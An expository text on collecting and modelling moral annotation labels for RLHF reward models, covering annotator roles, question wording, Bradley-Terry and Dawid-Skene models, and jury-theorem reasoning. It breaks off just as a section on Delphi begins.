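A developer could tag a choice as moral if the annotator answers at least 3 to the first question and yes to at least one of the others. Since each mark has counterexamples, a combination should be more reliable than any one question. But if a comparison takes 60 seconds and the questions add 20, annotators will complete a quarter fewer comparisons in the same time. The developer can ask the questions on only a sample and train a classifier to tag the rest, but the classifier will make mistakes. Some annotators may also start to see every choice as moral because they are asked about it repeatedly.

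With the tags, a developer can fit one score to the moral choices and another to the rest. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention such reward functions, which output several numbers instead of one. In the fraud example, the developer would then see that the polite, helpful reply scores higher on style but lower on morality.

Separate scores can also leave out relevant judgments. Of the 100 annotators who saw the choice about fraud, suppose that 60 of the 70 who preferred the refusal tag their choice as moral, but only 3 of the other 30 do. The moral score is then based on a 60 to 3 split, and the gap rises from 0.85 to ln(60/3), or about 3.0. The developer may want this, since it gives more weight to people who see the matter as moral. But it excludes the 27 people who chose the help and did not think of their choice as moral. Some of them may have thought the request harmless, which is relevant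 to whether the chatbot should refuse.

The developer still has to combine the scores, and she may want to limit how far better style can make up for a lower moral score. One of the two ways Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention is a strict ranking, in which the moral score always decides and style only breaks ties. But two replies rarely have exactly the same moral score, so a difference of 0.01, which may be only noise, would outweigh any improvement in clarity or usefulness. Most people's moral views aren't this rigid either, since many would accept a white lie to spare someone serious distress.

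The other option is to set a minimum moral score. The developer rules out any reply that falls below it and chooses among the rest by their other qualities. Those qualities can then outweigh small moral differences, but not serious wrongs. But she can't set the minimum from comparisons alone, because the Bradley-Terry model fixes only the gaps between scores. Adding 10 to every score would leave its predictions unchanged.

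To set the minimum, the developer therefore needs some labels in which people judge whether a single reply is acceptable. She also has to decide which mistakes are worse. A high minimum will make the chatbot refuse harmless requests, such as a novelist's question about how a fraud works, and a low one will let it give some real help with fraud.

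## Choosing annotators and wording the question

To set a minimum moral score, a developer needs annotators to say whether individual replies are acceptable. Whom she asks and how she words the question depend on what she wants the annotators to contribute.

### Three roles for annotators

Coyne distinguishes three roles that annotators can have in RLHF. In the extension role, they apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide, so the designers have no reason to keep a label they think is wrong. In the evidence role, annotators give the designers independent evidence about a fact or a community's views, and the designers would be irrational to ignore it. In the authority role, annotators represent the public and have some right to decide how the system behaves.

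Each role has consequences for how the developer collects labels:

| Role | Whom to recruit | Coyne's example of a question | Is agreement between annotators a fair quality check? | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Yes, and so is agreement with the designers' own labels | Usually a verdict |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | Yes | Usually a verdict |
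| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or people who know the community's views | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | No | A percentage |
| Authority | A random, representative group | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | No | Whichever is fairer, with majority rule as the usual starting point |

Agreement among annotators indicates quality only if they are all trying to judge the same thing, and reducing their labels to a single verdict makes sense only if their disagreement is noise around one answer.

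The advice about communities needs a correction because it covers two methods. Suppose that 60% of a community think it wrong to read a partner's messages without asking. If a developer asks a representative sample for their own views, about 60% will call it wrong, which is the figure she wants. If she instead asks people who know the community whether *most* people there think it wrong, all of them may correctly say yes, but she would be mistaken to record that 100% of the community condemn it. The second question has one right answer, so agreement is a fair check after all, and the developer should record a single verdict.

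### How the roles relate to the two readings

In the extension role, an annotator reports what the designers would say, so a label can be mistaken even if the designers' own judgment is only a matter of taste. For example, if they want a chatbot to sound neutral, an annotator who thinks they would like exclamation marks is wrong about them. Labels used as evidence about a fact can also be read as reports, as can labels used as evidence about a community when annotators describe what other people think. If annotators instead give their own views as members of the community, the developer can treat the labels as preferences and keep the share of annotators who gave each answer.

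Authority doesn't fit either reading neatly. Evidence gives designers a reason to believe something, and they may then infer that they should act on that belief. On Coyne's account, authority gives them a reason to act without first showing that anything is true.

Suppose the developer has agreed to let a representative group of 100 people decide what her chatbot says about the message-reading, and 60 vote that the chatbot should call it wrong. Her agreement gives her a reason to comply even if she is sure that the 60 are mistaken. Good evidence that they were unreliable would remove her reason to follow them if she were treating the votes as reports. If she were treating the votes as preferences, she would still need a reason to give the 60 what they favour. People also sometimes vote for a compromise, so a vote may not match what the voter prefers or believes.

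Annotators don't get this authority just by being hired. Coyne thinks they can acquire it if they are a random or representative selection of the population and the designers consent to it, which designers seldom do explicitly. One objection is that the designers set up the process and the annotators answer to them. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies with power over those same governments, and a company could do something similar. The comparison seems fair only if the company would follow a decision it disliked, because if it plans to review the votes and keep those it agrees with, the annotators are only giving advice.

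### Mixed roles and how they fail

According to Coyne, authority and extension are inconsistent. Designers who select annotators for agreement with themselves, or overrule them when they disagree, remove the independence that authority requires. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because annotators can't follow two standards at once. They don't conflict when the designers themselves want annotators to follow some other standard, such as the community's.

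Coyne thinks the most plausible combination of roles for annotators is authority and evidence. He borrows a comparison with juries from the philosopher David Estlund: people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are chosen at random. An annotator in both roles may still feel torn between saying what she thinks is true and representing people like herself.

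Developers who don't settle on a coherent role risk three kinds of failure:

- **Self-defeat.** Some parts of the process work against others. For example, a developer wants to learn a community's standards but drops annotators who disagree with her.
- **Fragmentation.** The instructions are so vague that annotators take on different roles. Told to make sure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", one may apply company policy, another her own values and a third what she thinks the public wants.
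- **Misattribution.** A company describes the process as one thing and runs it as another. If it claims to have deferred to experts or the public but kept control of the judgments, it appears less responsible for harmful outputs than it is.

Coyne suggests that fragmentation may partly explain why annotators in published studies often agree so little. They could also disagree because they understand the same word differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Asking the same people again won't reveal these differences, because each can apply her own meaning consistently. The developer has to ask them what they took the word to mean.

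Annotators may also bring in moral considerations that nobody asked for. In *Just a strange pic*, a 2025 study of image-safety annotation, a classifier found no moral language in the instructions but detected it in 24.4% of annotators' comments, compared with 7.0% of the prompts used to generate the images. A moral comment doesn't prove that the annotator based her safety label on it, but the finding suggests that leaving moral words out of the question won't keep moral judgment out of the labels.

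Misattribution is hard to detect from outside a company. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) examined OpenAI's public reports, system cards and product documentation from 2017 onwards, treating RLHF as both a survey and a form of content moderation. They found that current disclosures about RLHF don't give enough information to judge how well deployed systems serve people with different values.

### Inviting annotators' views or imposing a standard

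Instructions can reduce fragmentation by making clear whose standard annotators should apply. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive guidelines, which invite annotators' own views, from prescriptive guidelines, which give everyone one standard. Descriptive guidelines suit a researcher who wants to know what people find hateful, while prescriptive ones suit a platform enforcing a content policy and so fit Coyne's extension role.

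To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 crowd workers into three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts. They measured agreement as a percentage and by Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree as often as chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | Give your own opinion and disregard what others might think | 73.90% | 0.20 |
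| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed criteria, and a request to disregard personal feelings | 93.72% | 0.78 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A short definition | 72.50% | 0.15 |

Agreement was 73.90%, but the kappa of 0.20 implies that chance alone would have produced about 67%. Röttger and colleagues chose only posts on which earlier annotators had split two to one, so agreement on ordinary posts would probably be higher.

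Annotators who received only a short definition agreed no more than those who gave their personal opinions. Asking annotators to apply criteria evidently doesn't give them a shared standard unless they know in some detail what the criteria are. Röttger and colleagues credit the detailed guidelines for the high agreement among annotators who received them. They are probably mostly right, but those annotators were also the only ones asked to set their feelings aside, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed.

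High agreement shows that annotators applied the same standard, but the standard may be a bad one. Röttger and colleagues treat disagreement under prescriptive guidelines as a reason to act, because either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines need revising. Under descriptive guidelines, disagreement may be a real difference of opinion or a careless mistake, and the agreement figure doesn't show which. Prescriptive guidelines also let outsiders read the standard and object to it, but they can't cover every case, and annotators fill the gaps with their own judgment.

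A developer who wants a range of views needs many annotators for each item. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative sample takes dozens or even hundreds, which is expensive. One study they cite collected toxicity labels from 641 people, but for only 15 texts. Suppose that 60% of a population would call the message-reading wrong and a developer asks five randomly chosen members. A majority of the five will say "not wrong" about 32% of the time. Five labels may be enough to check whether annotators are applying a detailed policy correctly, but they give a very poor estimate of what a population thinks.

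### Asking about features or asking about violations

Even with a fixed rule, the wording of the question can change the answers. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, wrote fictional rules for office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in an apartment building and comments on an online forum. Each rule forbade three features. The pet code, for instance, forbade dogs that were large, poorly groomed or aggressive in appearance.

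One group of participants read the rule, said whether the dog broke it, and then marked which features justified their answer. Another group never saw the rule and said only whether each feature was present. The researchers then counted a dog as a violation if a participant in this second group had marked any of the features. For each rule, twenty people in each group labelled each of 2,000 objects. The whole study had 3,373 participants.

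People who knew the rule found fewer violations, although both methods should logically give the same verdicts. On average, their share of labels indicating a violation was lower by less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and by 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. They also reported 11 of the 12 features less often. The difference in verdicts tended to be greatest for disputed cases. The groups' verdicts differed significantly for 37.8% of all meals, but for 63.3% of meals on which at least 20% of the feature-based labels disagreed.

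Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether people who knew the rule labelled differently only because they had more context. They told a further group the purpose of the question, for example to find dogs suited to small indoor spaces. This group's labels still differed significantly from those of people who judged violations directly. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation, because a wrong accusation may harm someone. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

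The difference also appeared in trained models. Balagopalan and colleagues trained some classifiers on the feature-based verdicts and others on the direct ones, then tested both against direct verdicts on new objects. For all four rules, classifiers trained on feature-based verdicts were less accurate and wrongly reported violations more often. The average accuracy loss was as large as the loss from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels, or from removing 50% to 95% of the data.

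These classifiers were too harsh by the standard of people who judged violations directly. That is the right standard if a developer wants to reproduce human decisions about violations. But if there is a correct answer about whether a dog is large, either group could be mistaken. The gap may also be a different size for ordinary material, because the researchers picked objects that arguably had at least one forbidden feature. Breaking a pet code is also different from acting wrongly.

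Still, the study is a warning against building moral labels from separate factual answers. A developer might ask whether the person read the messages secretly and whether the partner would be upset, then record "wrong" whenever both answers are yes. Before using these labels, she should compare them with direct moral verdicts on a sample of the same items.

### Choosing a role for a moral question

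Coyne recommends choosing the annotators' role according to what standard, if any, determines the answer. If the standard doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, as with the correct dose of a medicine, annotators should normally provide evidence. If a community's beliefs or values set the standard, as with offensiveness, they should provide evidence about that community. If reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter, the developer should choose between extension and authority.

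A company has some right to decide how its own product sounds, which favours extension for matters of style. Extension also keeps responsibility clearly with the company. Authority is more legitimate when a decision affects many people, because otherwise a few designers would be deciding for everyone.

For a moral question, Coyne's advice seems to require the developer to decide first whether there is an independent moral standard. One of his own examples suggests a way to avoid this. He accepts that there is a fact about who won the 2020 US election, but he still recommends the authority role for deciding whether a chatbot should say who won or decline to answer. A developer can treat what is true and what a chatbot should say as separate questions and assign them different roles.

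Likewise, a realist may think there is a fact about whether the message-reading is wrong and still let a representative group decide whether a chatbot should tell users it is wrong. An expressivist could also let the group decide, or leave the decision to company policy.

Coyne also advises developers to split annotation into separate dimensions and design a process for each. Even "helpfulness" combines correctness, coherence, complexity and length. Separate processes cost more, and someone still has to decide how much each dimension counts. Coyne replies that a single score already contains such weights, which usually nobody has defended, and that developers can apply the same three roles when deciding who should set them.

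### Four ways to ask about the messages

Suppose annotators read that Robin looked through a partner's messages without asking. The developer could put any of these questions to them:

| Version | Question | What a sincere "yes" is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Own attitude | Do you personally disapprove of what Robin did? Answer for yourself, whatever other people would say. | The annotator disapproves of it |
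| Moral verdict | Was it morally wrong for Robin to do this? Give your considered view, even if most people would disagree. | The annotator judges it wrong; also that it *is* wrong, if there is separate reason to trust her judgment |
| Community norm | Do more than half of adults in this country think it is wrong to do this? Answer even if you disagree with them. | Most adults there think it wrong, if she knows their views well |
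| Company policy | Under the attached policy, should the chatbot describe what Robin did as wrong? Apply the policy even if you disagree with it. | The policy requires the chatbot to call it wrong, if she has understood the policy |

An annotator could consistently answer yes, yes, no and no. She disapproves of what Robin did and judges it wrong, but she believes most people don't mind, and the policy tells the chatbot not to pass judgment on users' relationships.

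An annotator's answers about her own attitude and about the moral question will usually match. Expressivists would expect this, because they think a moral verdict expresses the kind of attitude that the answer about her attitude reports. But people also disapprove of things they consider merely foolish or undignified, so a "yes" to the attitude question is weaker evidence of *moral* disapproval than a verdict that something is wrong.

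A 60/40 split means something different for each version of the question. If 60 of 100 representative annotators say they disapprove, roughly 60% of the population probably disapproves. If 60 say that most adults think reading the messages is wrong, either 40 or 60 annotators have misjudged their community. A 60/40 split on the policy question suggests that the policy is unclear or that many annotators haven't understood it. If annotators split 60/40 on the moral verdict, the developer can't tell from the split alone whether to preserve it or look for a right answer.

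To let annotators decide what the chatbot says, the developer would have to ask them whether it *should* tell users that Robin acted wrongly, and explain that the group's decision will be binding. None of the four questions does this. Some annotators who think Robin acted wrongly would vote no because they don't want chatbots to moralise, so the developer can't count moral verdicts as votes on what the chatbot should say.

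Every version should also offer "no view" as an answer, so that annotators without an opinion don't have to tick "no". Ghafouri and colleagues note that the distribution of survey answers shifts dramatically when respondents can say they don't know.

The developer should store the exact question and instructions with the labels. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend that anyone who produces a dataset disclose the labelling prompts and say which uses the data is suited to. Without the question, a later user who sees only "yes" and "no" could train a moral classifier on answers about company policy.

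## Fitting the labels as choices or as fallible reports

A developer can fit either a preference model or a latent-truth model to labels that split 60/40 over the message-reading. The two models give similar results with five votes but very different results with 100.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two replies, the chance that an annotator chooses A over B is

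P(A over B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*d*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

Here *d* is the gap between the scores, e is about 2.718, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

A 60% share gives a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, whether it comes from 60 votes out of 100 or 600 out of 1,000. The larger sample only makes the estimate more precise. A result of 60 out of 100 is compatible with a true share of roughly 50% to 70%, and 600 out of 1,000 with roughly 57% to 63%.

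A developer could estimate a separate score for each reply if annotators compared it with others many times. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give the example of a public league table of chatbots, with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons. In reward modelling, by contrast, each reply usually appears in only one comparison, and the developer also needs scores for replies that nobody has seen yet. She therefore trains a neural network to compute the score from the text. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the usual training loss for one comparison:

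loss = −ln σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂))

Here *x* is the user's prompt, *y*₁ is the reply that the annotator chose, *y*₂ is the one she rejected, and *r* is the network's score. The loss is small when the chosen reply scores much higher, and training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over all comparisons. When 60 annotators choose one reply and 40 the other, the average is −0.6 ln σ(*d*) − 0.4 ln σ(−*d*):

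| Gap | Predicted share for the majority's choice | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 |
| 0.41 | 60% | 0.673 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.927 |

The loss is lowest when the gap is 0.41, because the 40 dissenting votes penalise any larger gap. But if the developer has only one vote on a pair, a larger gap always lowers the loss. The network then predicts 60% only if it is trained on many similar pairs on which people disagreed and has to score them alike. Lambert notes that developers commonly train on the data only once to avoid overfitting.

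### Whether the scores measure preference or quality

The Bradley-Terry model doesn't commit a developer to the preference reading, as the example of comparing boxes by weight showed. Sun and colleagues derive the model from three assumptions. Each reply has a fixed true value, which they call its "oracle utility". Each annotator adds a personal bias to the value of each reply and chooses the reply with the higher total. Across annotators, the differences between these biases follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal curve. On this account, the 40 annotators who chose the other reply did so because their biases outweighed its lower value. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise says the model describes noisy comparisons of a hidden reward, though only as a local approximation to a complex process.

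If there is no true value and annotators like the replies to different degrees, the same formula follows and the comparisons would look the same. What Sun and colleagues call a bias is then part of a person's taste, and the score is an average across people.

The size of the gap matters most to a developer who wants to preserve the 60% share. A developer who thinks the scores track quality may care only about which reply scores higher. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank replies correctly, since its purpose is to identify the better one. A correct ranking is enough for a system that generates several replies and shows the user the best one. But however carefully the developer estimated the 60/40 split, it disappears from that system's output, as it does from the output of a chatbot trained hard on the score.

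The exact gap also depends on the assumed curve. With a normal curve of standard deviation 1 in place of the logistic one, a 60% share gives a gap of 0.25.

### The Dawid-Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate errors in patient records when nobody knew the patient's true response. Their model has since become the standard latent-truth model. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, apply it to labels for word meanings. Its parts are:

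- *z*(*i*), the hidden true category of item *i*, such as "wrong" or "not wrong"
- π(*k*), the share of all items whose true category is *k*
- θ(*j*, *k*, *l*), the chance that annotator *j* gives the label *l* to an item whose true category is *k*
- *y*(*i*, *j*), the label that annotator *j* actually gave item *i*

By Bayes' rule, the probability that the true category of item *i* is *k*, given the labels, is

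P(*z*(*i*) = *k* | labels) ∝ π(*k*) × the product, over all annotators *j* who labelled the item, of θ(*j*, *k*, *y*(*i*, *j*))

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The developer calculates the right-hand side for each category, then divides each result by their total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Passonneau and Carpenter give an example with two categories and three annotators. Suppose that the categories are "wrong" and "not wrong", and that 20% of the acts are wrong:

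| Annotator | Chance of labelling a wrong act "wrong" | Chance of labelling an acceptable act "wrong" | Her label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 40% | Wrong |
| 2 | 65% | 30% | Wrong |
| 3 | 90% | 20% | Not wrong |

For "wrong", the product is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975. For "not wrong", it is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768. The probability of "wrong" is therefore 11%, although two of the three annotators chose it. This is partly because few of the acts are wrong. But even if half of them were, the probability would be only 34%, because annotator 3 is much more accurate than the others.

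In practice, the developer knows neither the true categories nor the error rates. She can estimate both with a loop:

1. Start with a guess about each item, such as the share of annotators who called it wrong.
2. Treat these guesses as the probabilities of the true categories. Use them to estimate how common each category is and how often each annotator gives each label.
3. Put these estimates into the formula above to get new probabilities for each item.
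4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

This procedure is the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which Dawid and Skene call slow but sure. It can estimate error rates without any correct answers because how often annotators agree depends on how accurate they are. Suppose that three annotators, Ana, Ben and Cleo, label many items, that each is as accurate on one category as on the other, and that they err independently. Ana agrees with each of the others on 68% of items, but Ben and Cleo agree with each other on only 58%.

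Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong. If *a* is their rate of agreement and *p* and *q* are their chances of being right, then 2*a* − 1 = (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1). Applying this equation to the three pairs' rates of agreement gives Ana a 95% chance of being right, and Ben and Cleo 70% each. If Ana labels an act "not wrong" and the other two label it "wrong", and wrong and not-wrong acts are equally common, Ana has a 78% chance of being right.

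### The 60/40 vote as evidence

Suppose that each of the 100 annotators is right 70% of the time, that they err independently, and that "wrong" and "not wrong" are equally likely before anyone votes. Each vote for "wrong" multiplies the odds that "wrong" is the correct answer by 7/3 (0.7/0.3), and each vote for "not wrong" divides them by 7/3. Opposite votes cancel, so the final odds depend only on the difference between the two vote counts.

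After a 3–2 vote, the odds that the majority is right are 7 to 3, a probability of 70%. After a 60–40 vote, the odds are (7/3)²⁰ to 1, or about 23 million to 1.

Condorcet, the eighteenth-century French mathematician, worked out the formula behind this result. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, generalises it to cases in which one answer is more likely from the start:

odds after the vote = odds before the vote × (*p* / (1 − *p*))^*m*

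Here *p* is each person's chance of being right and *m* is the margin. If only a fifth of such acts are wrong, a 3–2 vote for "wrong" leaves a 37% probability that the act is wrong, so the developer should still conclude that it is probably not wrong. A 60–40 vote for "wrong" far outweighs the same starting odds.

But a 60–40 vote should make her doubt the 70% figure. If "wrong" is the right answer and annotators independently get it right 70% of the time, about 70 of the 100 should say "wrong". Sixty or fewer would say it only about 2% of the time. If "not wrong" is the right answer, only 40 were right, which is far less likely still. The formula gives such an extreme result because it compares only these two explanations, and the second fits the vote much worse than the first.

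Collecting more votes doesn't solve the problem. If 600 of 1,000 annotators answer "wrong", the formula gives a chance below 1 in 10⁷³ that the majority is mistaken. But if annotators were right 70% of the time, as the formula assumes, 600 or fewer of the 1,000 would be right less than once in a billion times.

Atkinson and Romeijn (2009), in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, treat a close vote as evidence that the question is hard. A 60/40 split among 100 people would be unremarkable if their chance of being right were anywhere from about 50% to 69%. Atkinson and Romeijn start by treating every value between 50% and 100% as equally likely, and then let the votes inform the estimate. The result is much less confident:

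| Vote | Bradley-Terry gap | Chance that the majority is mistaken, if annotators are right 70% of the time | The same chance, if their reliability is unknown but above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 0.41 | 30% | 34% |
| 60–40 | 0.41 | 4 in 100 million | 2.3% |
| 600–400 | 0.41 | Below 1 in 10⁷³ | About 1 in 9 billion |

Treating reliability as unknown rather than fixed can also reverse which of two votes is more convincing. List compares a 12–0 vote with a 507–493 vote. If reliability is fixed, the 507–493 vote is stronger evidence because its margin is 14 rather than 12. If reliability is unknown, the 12–0 vote is stronger, with about a 1 in 8,000 chance of being mistaken, compared with about 1 in 3 for the 507–493 vote.

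The 2.3% can also be read as a probability about what most people would say. Suppose the 100 annotators are a random sample of a large population, and the developer has no idea beforehand what share of that population would say "wrong". After a 60–40 vote for "wrong", the same calculation gives a 2.3% chance that fewer than half of the population would say it. Atkinson and Romeijn need only assume that people are right more often than not to turn this into a result about the right answer.

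### Condorcet's jury theorem and shared errors

Under Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, if voters judge independently and each has the same chance of being right, above one half, a majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches 1. This is the probability before anyone has voted. With annotators who are right 70% of the time, a majority of five is right 84% of the time. Once the developer sees that the vote was 3–2, the figure drops to 70%, because the 84% also covers votes of 4–1 and 5–0.

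The theorem assumes a right answer that exists independently of the vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that this doesn't require moral realism. For example, if a society's existing practices determine what is right, an annotator can still be right or wrong about it. But the theorem isn't useful for a question whose answer the vote creates, such as one that an assembly of annotators has real authority to decide.

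Annotators who never meet can still share errors, as in the disease experiment described earlier, so keeping them apart does not guarantee that their labels are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the resulting dilemma. We can restore independence by considering each set of shared influences separately, but some of those influences will be misleading, and under them most people will be wrong. A very large majority is then right only as often as the shared influences lead most people to the right answer.

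Suppose that 80% of stories are clear and annotators judge them correctly 80% of the time. The other 20% contain a misleading detail, and annotators judge those correctly only 30% of the time. Overall, annotators are still right 70% of the time. But the majority of a very large group would get the clear stories right and the misleading ones wrong, so it would be right on 80% of stories, and adding more annotators would not raise that figure.

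In this example, the 60–40 vote is evidence for the minority's answer. Clear stories tend to produce votes of about 80–20 for the right answer, and misleading ones votes of about 70–30 for the wrong answer. A 60–40 vote is closer to the second pattern. If the two answers were equally likely at the start, the odds are about 900 to 1 that the minority is right. That figure isn't reliable, because it assumes there are exactly two kinds of story. But the example shows that an average reliability of 70% can support opposite conclusions about the same vote, depending on how the errors are distributed.

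### The reversal problem

The labels provide some evidence about whether errors are shared, but they can't show whether annotators are right more often than not. The equations for Ana, Ben and Cleo have a second solution, in which Ana is right 5% of the time and the other two 30%. The rates of agreement are the same in both solutions, because multiplying two negative numbers gives the same result as multiplying two positive ones. The second solution reverses the first's classification of every act as wrong or acceptable.

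The same thing happens with the 100 votes. If the correct label is "wrong" and annotators are right 70% of the time, any particular set of 60 votes for "wrong" and 40 against has probability 0.7⁶⁰ × 0.3⁴⁰. The probability is the same if the correct label is "not wrong" and annotators are right 30% of the time, because each vote for "wrong" still has probability 0.7. In a full Dawid-Skene model, the developer can reverse every hidden answer, adjust the error rates and category shares to match, and get exactly the same fit.

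*Working Dawid-Skene example with simulation*, a post on the forum for the statistical language Stan, supplies partial starting values because the fit otherwise switches between solutions with very accurate annotators and solutions with very inaccurate ones. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a related limit. The model can learn to reverse the labels of one annotator who is always wrong, but if too many annotators are always wrong, it can't separate "the truth from the lies". They found no sign of such annotators in their own data.

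Usually the developer starts the loop from the majority vote or tells the software to expect annotators to do better than chance. This is easy to justify for word meanings, since fluent speakers mostly know them. With moral labels, the developer is in effect claiming that these annotators are usually right about what is wrong. If the labels were about slavery and came from a society in which nearly everyone accepted it, a Dawid-Skene model that started from the majority vote would classify slavery as acceptable and give the few abolitionists high error rates. The reversed solution would fit the labels just as well, but the developer would need a moral reason to prefer it.

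She might add test items whose answers hardly anyone disputes, such as whether torturing a child for fun is wrong. If annotators get these right, she can discard the solution in which they are wrong about nearly everything. This precaution is sensible, although the answers to the test items are moral judgments too. But good results on easy items don't show that the annotators are reliable about message-reading, where they disagree, because people who all condemn torture may still make the same mistakes about privacy.

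### Models in between

A developer who trains her classifier on "60%" instead of "wrong" is using soft labels, which are probabilities. A latent-truth model also produces probabilities, but they mean something different. After a 3–2 vote for "wrong", the soft label could be 60%, the share of votes, or 70%, the chance that "wrong" is correct. After a 60–40 vote, it could be 60% or over 99.99999%. If a file contains only the number, the next user can't tell which of the two it is.

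The model can also allow items to differ in difficulty. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, report that the Dawid-Skene model adjusts for annotators' accuracy but fails to reproduce the distribution of real ratings. They propose a more general model of measurement error, which they use to infer "consensus categories". The term suits moral labels because it leaves open whether the consensus is correct. With a difficulty parameter, the developer can attribute a 60/40 split to the message-reading case being hard, instead of having to treat the split as a very unlikely event.

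Difficulty won't explain a split between people who hold different views. For that, the developer can give each group of annotators its own hidden answer. Suppose that, judging by their labels on many other stories, 55 of the 100 annotators form one group and 45 another. In the first group, 50 call the message-reading wrong, and in the second only 10 do:

| Group | "Wrong" | "Not wrong" | The group's likely answer | Labels that may be slips |
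|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (55 people) | 50 | 5 | Wrong | 5 |
| Second (45 people) | 10 | 35 | Not wrong | 10 |

A model with a single hidden answer would count at least 40 labels as errors, whereas this one counts 15. It also lets the developer correct for an unbalanced sample. Coyne suggests this correction may be appropriate when annotators provide evidence or have authority. If the two groups are equally large in the population, the estimated share who call the act wrong falls from 60% to about 57%. The developer still has to decide what to do with two answers, and a reward model that gives each reply one score cannot represent both.

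She can go further and model each annotator's norms. One simple version predicts a person's verdict from features of the story:

P(annotator *j* calls story *i* wrong) = σ(*w*(*j*, 1) × *x*(*i*, 1) + *w*(*j*, 2) × *x*(*i*, 2) − *t*(*j*))

Here *x*(*i*, 1) is 1 if the person read the messages secretly and 0 otherwise, and *x*(*i*, 2) is 1 if they feared violence from the partner and 0 otherwise. The weights *w* are how much each feature counts for annotator *j*, and *t*(*j*) is her threshold for calling something wrong. If her weights are 3 and −4 and *t*(*j*) is 1, she has an 88% chance of condemning secret reading when the reader did not fear violence, but only a 12% chance when they did.

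In place of a hidden moral truth, this model has something closer to Gibbard's norms, and an annotator's label can be a mistake by her own standards. An unexpected label may also mean that the developer left out a feature that mattered to the annotator, so the developer should look at the story before correcting the label. The model needs many labels from each annotator. When there are few, the developer can use a hierarchical version, which starts each annotator's estimate near the group average and moves it away from that average as her labels accumulate.

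### What held-out labels can test

To compare these models, a developer can fit each one to some of the labels and measure how well it predicts the rest. Suppose that 60% of people would call the message-reading wrong. A model that predicts 60% has an average loss of 0.673 per new vote. A latent-truth model that treats "wrong" as correct and assumes raters are 70% reliable has a loss of 0.696, slightly worse than the 0.693 from predicting 50%.

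Other checks use patterns that the two accounts predict differently. The middle column below assumes that annotators are right 70% of the time on every item and that each answer is an independent attempt. The last column assumes that annotators have settled views.

| Check | Independent attempts, right 70% of the time | Settled views that differ between people |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same people again about the same story | 58% repeat their first answer | Nearly all repeat it |
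| Compare the share who say "wrong" across many stories, with 100 annotators for each | Shares cluster near 70% and 30% | Shares can fall anywhere |
| See whether dissent about one story predicts dissent about a similar one | It doesn't | It often does |

If the results match the last column, a simple latent-truth model is a poor choice. They don't refute the report reading, though, because people can persistently hold a false belief, and people with similar backgrounds can share one. A latent-truth model with varying difficulty, lasting errors and groups of annotators could reproduce all three patterns.

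The Bradley-Terry model also makes a testable prediction. If 60% of annotators choose reply A over B and 60% choose B over C, the two score gaps add up to 0.81, so about 69% should choose A over C. If only 50% do, one score per reply isn't enough to describe the choices. For Dawid-Skene models, the R software described in *rater1.3.2 package* provides a standard measure of fit and includes tools for the hierarchical version.

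Held-out labels can show whether one hidden answer per item predicts votes better than a separate answer for each group, or whether a story needs more detail, but they can't show that the hidden answer is morally right. A model and its reversed counterpart predict the same votes, so more labels wouldn't help to choose between them. Votes also can't distinguish a model whose hidden answer is the moral truth from one whose hidden answer is only what people have learned to say. A developer who reports a 97.7% probability that the message-reading is wrong has added her own view that these annotators can be trusted on such questions, and she should record that view alongside the number.

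## Delphi-style classifiers and preference-trained reward models compared

Developers of value models seldom say whether they treated labels as preferences or as belief reports, but their procedures usually show which. Delphi and the reward models that OpenAI and Anthropic described in 2022 are useful to compare because their developers explained in some detail how they collected and used the labels. All three systems are now old, so their accuracy is weak evidence about current models.

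### How Delphi's labels came about

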